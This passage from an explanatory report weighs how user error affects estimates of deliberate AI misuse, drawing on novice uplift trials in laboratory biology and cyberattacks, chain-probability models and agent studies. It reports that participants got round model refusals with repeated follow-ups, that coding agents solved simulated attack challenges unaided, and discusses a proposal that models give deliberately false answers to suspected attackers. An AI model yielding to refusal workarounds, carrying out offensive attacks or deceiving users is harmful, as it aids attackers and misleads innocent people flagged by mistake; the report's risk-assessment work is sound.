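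Zhao recommends light monitoring between full assessments. The developer can use chat logs to measure how many people ask about emergencies, how often the assistant asks a question before it answers, and how many users leave at that point. It can't measure r or h from the logs, so it would also have to contact a sample of consenting users a few days later and ask what they did and what a doctor told them. People who died or ended up in intensive care would be missing from the replies, so the survey would tend to make the assistant look safer than it is.

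## What does user error change in estimates of deliberate misuse?

People who intend harm ask vague questions, misread answers and bungle practical steps, just as patients asking about a headache do. These errors usually make an attempt to cause harm fail, so user error lowers the risk of deliberate misuse, although it raises the risk of accidental harm.

Uplift is the gain that people get from a model over a search engine. A model's score on a test of dangerous knowledge does not measure uplift, but several trials in 2025 and 2026 measured it for novices.

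### Trials with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks in a real laboratory to work alone on five benign tasks that resemble stages of more dangerous work. They had a goal for each task but no instructions, and could try again as often as they liked. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading AI models with the safety filters turned off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

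In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) studied 57 novices working entirely on a computer. The novices answered hard biology questions or solved coding problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The researchers randomly assigned the 47 participants with a technical background to work with or without AI. The other ten alternated between the two, so the trial was only partly randomised.

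In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a study for the UK AI Security Institute, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave AI tools to a randomly chosen half of 157 participants. All the participants then attempted three simulated attacks, each with several steps.

| Outcome | With AI | Without AI | Effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory: all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | Risk ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
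| Laboratory: growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | Risk ratio 1.25 (about 0.97 to 1.60) |
| Laboratory: a typical task, estimated from all five | | | Risk ratio 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |
| Computer-based biology: accuracy | Just over 17% | About 5% | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Cyber: easiest attack, novices | | | 18 points higher, could be chance |
| Cyber: easiest attack, technical users | | | 5 points higher, could be chance |

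The laboratory trial found no uplift on its main outcome but can't rule out a large one. With an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, AI could have cut the success rate to under 2% or raised it to about 17%. So few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, which is better evidence of some benefit. The steps aren't independent, though, because someone who drops out early is missing from every later step.

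Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Their accuracy was about three and a half times as high with AI, which is still a large gain. The result probably differs from the laboratory findings partly because a novice taking a test can submit the model's answer without understanding it.

Even on these tests, people often did worse than the models they were using. On one, novices with AI scored 25%, while the best model alone scored 49%. The clearest exception was a test whose questions some participants had found online. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, so deference could help an attacker whose assistant is usually right, even though it endangers a patient who gets wrong advice.

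### From an attempt to a success

A chain estimate multiplies the chance of an attempt by the chance of getting through each later step. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) uses a similar approach for whole attacks, estimating how AI affects the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much harm they do. For one person's use of an assistant, the calculation is

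P(success) = P(attempt) × P(useful answer) × P(understands it) × P(carries out the steps)

Each probability after the first is conditional on getting that far. These values are invented to show how the calculation works:

| Step | With an assistant | With a search engine |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts it at all | 15% | 10% |
| Obtains a useful answer | 50% | 40% |
| Understands the answer | 50% | 50% |
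| Carries out the steps | 20% | 15% |
| Success per attempt | 5% | 3% |
| Success among everyone with the intention | 0.75% | 0.3% |

If the same model answered 90% of test questions correctly, an analyst who used that score as the chance of success would overstate it by a factor of 18. An uplift trial would come much closer, but it would give a ratio of 1.7 (5% to 3%) when the overall ratio is 2.5, because trials recruit people to attempt the task and so can't measure whether AI leads more people to try. This omission could matter in practice, since Aguirre and colleagues found that novices gained most on the first questions of each attack, and think AI may have given them basic skills, motivation to continue, or both.

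The laboratory trial provides real values for part of the chain. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans used participants' notebooks and chat transcripts to reconstruct one task, in which people had to choose materials and a method before starting any hands-on work.

| Stage reached by the group with AI | People | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
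| Assigned to the group | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right materials | 33 | 55% |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 | 88% |
| Succeeded | 12 | 41% |

The trial's original records counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong ones and then used those. On the original count, only 12 of the 56 people ready to start the practical work succeeded (21%), so a lack of hand skills looked like the main obstacle. On the new count, the success rate nearly doubles, and much of the failure comes from the choice of materials, which people could make entirely on a computer.

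The models often gave wrong advice, so many of these failures were not user errors. If better advice had got all 60 people to the practical stage, and 41% of them had succeeded there, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly despite the bad advice may also have been more capable in the laboratory.

### Why an attacker is not a reactor operator

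Human reliability analysis (HRA) covers trained people who want the system to be safe and usually have one chance to act before a deadline. Because these operators are trained, their error rates would underestimate a novice's. The performance shaping factors (PSFs) listed in HRA methods describe what helps or hinders someone who is cooperating with the designer, and don't include safeguards meant to stop the user. Refusing a request is one such safeguard. In the cyber trial, half the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups to get round the refusal.

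Nuclear analysts err on the safe side by assuming a high error probability. In an estimate of deliberate misuse, that assumption would make the assistant look safer, so the cautious choice is to assume a low one. Researchers found at Halden that analysts underestimated failures at hard tasks, a bias that would exaggerate the risk of misuse. Forecasters in a companion study to the laboratory trial made this kind of mistake when they expected 27% of the group with AI to complete the core tasks, about five times the actual rate.

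HRA methods can allow for recovery, but only within the time available. An attacker whose attempt fails can often start again the next day. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Repetition also changes the size of the uplift. At the search engine's 3% success rate, 20 attempts give a 46% chance of at least one success. The assistant's advantage grows from 2 percentage points to about 18, although the ratio between the two rates falls from 1.7 to 1.4.

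Independence is a strong assumption, and the result changes a lot without it. In each of these cases, the average chance on the first attempt is 5%:

| What happens over 20 attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Attempts are independent | 64% |
| A quarter of people have a 20% chance each time, and the rest can never succeed | 25% |
| One failure in ten ends the effort, through discovery or discouragement | 33% |
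| The chance rises by one percentage point after each failure | 96% |

An assistant can affect all of these. It may speed up learning by explaining what went wrong, or encourage someone who would otherwise have given up. Aguirre and colleagues advise companies to prepare for more persistent attackers. In the laboratory, participants with AI needed fewer attempts to grow cells successfully.

The trial's 5.2% is the share of people who succeeded after eight weeks of unlimited attempts, so using it in the formula as the chance per attempt, and thereby raising it to 64%, would count the retries twice. A determined person might have longer than eight weeks and could study in the evenings, which the trial's rules prohibited. But an attacker would also have to obtain the materials and fully equipped laboratory that the researchers supplied.

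### Can a developer count on attackers making mistakes?

The case for including user error is that estimates without it tend to be too high, as the forecasts for the laboratory trial were. Almost nobody in the cyber trial completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Overstating the risk can also do harm by leading to stricter safeguards, which block more legitimate scientific questions.

One reason not to rely on user error is that the errors may disappear when the model changes. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled participants in 2025, and handled badly written prompts much better. A novice who asks the same poor question may now get a usable answer.

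Agents remove steps that users would otherwise get wrong. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the challenges from the cyber trial to Claude Code, using models available in April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, whereas participants had struggled even with eight hours and a chatbot. The prompts contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and a person only had to step in when a process got stuck. In the invented chain above, an agent that reliably understood and carried out every useful answer would raise success per attempt from 5% to 50%.

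Retries by an agent are also cheap. The whole set of challenges cost less than $20, so running it 20 times would cost under $400. One model also used progress that another had made earlier on the same system. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that agents' progress was proportional to the logarithm of the computing power used for each attempt, with no sign of levelling off. Each tenfold increase in computing power therefore produced about the same further gain.

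These results make it unsafe to assume that a novice's lack of skill will cause a computer-based attack to fail. A real attack could still fail because defenders might notice it and respond, whereas the RAND challenges had no defenders.

The evidence on physical work is less settled. Someone still has to handle the materials, and both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn more from watching a technique than from reading about it. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an outside company's test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow with benign organisms GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out alone. A simulation can show whether the model plans the work correctly, but not whether a novice could follow the plan by hand.

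A developer can reasonably allow for user error at a practical step if people still fail at it with the current model's help. When the model changes, the developer should drop that allowance until someone has measured the step again. Anthropic does not treat novices' errors as sufficient protection. It judges, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It therefore released the general version, Fable 5.1, with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor.

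### Keeping accidents and misuse apart

Zhang and colleagues point out that wider access to expert knowledge creates danger from both malicious people and well-meaning people who are not careful enough. A developer should estimate these risks separately, because the same change to an assistant can reduce one and increase the other. For example, an assistant that asks for missing details protects a patient who forgot to mention a symptom, but it also helps an attacker who asked a poor question.

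One proposed safeguard would rely on user error. Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but wrong answers may deter attackers more than refusals do, because an attacker who is refused knows to look elsewhere. Their participants were overconfident: when novices with AI said they were 100% sure, they were right only about 45% of the time. But any system that identifies attackers will sometimes flag a student or a worried parent, who would then receive deliberately false advice, so the safeguard would cause accidents while reducing deliberate misuse.

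### Evidence that would settle the disagreement

The most useful evidence would come from repeating the laboratory trial with a current model. If the earlier failures came mainly from bad advice, many more novices should succeed. If they came mainly from a lack of practical skill, novices should choose the right materials and methods but still fail to carry out the experiments.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a suitable design and pilots it on a harmless engineering task, making a program run faster. Participants were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Adding a group without AI would measure uplift, and running each model alone would show how much users lose by using it badly. If that loss shrank from one model to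 the next, it would be unsafe to rely on user error to limit misuse.

Such a trial would also have to record every attempt to estimate how fast people learn and how many give up. It should include people who already use AI well, since 40% of the participants given AI in the laboratory trial never uploaded an image for the model to examine. Showing that AI raises completion from 5% to 10% would take about 430 people per group. Measuring success at intermediate steps would take fewer people, because success at those steps is more common.

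In an essay published by METR (2026), one of the people who ran the $1.9 million laboratory trial says it was harder to recruit people who could run such a study than to pay for it. Four leading models came out while the trial was under way. He proposes running a trial about every six months to check the faster tests that developers run on each model. That schedule works only if a developer can tighten safeguards after release, which is impossible once anyone can download the model.

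Even a clear result on uplift would leave assessors to judge how much that uplift changes the likelihood of harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a future finding of fivefold uplift with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.
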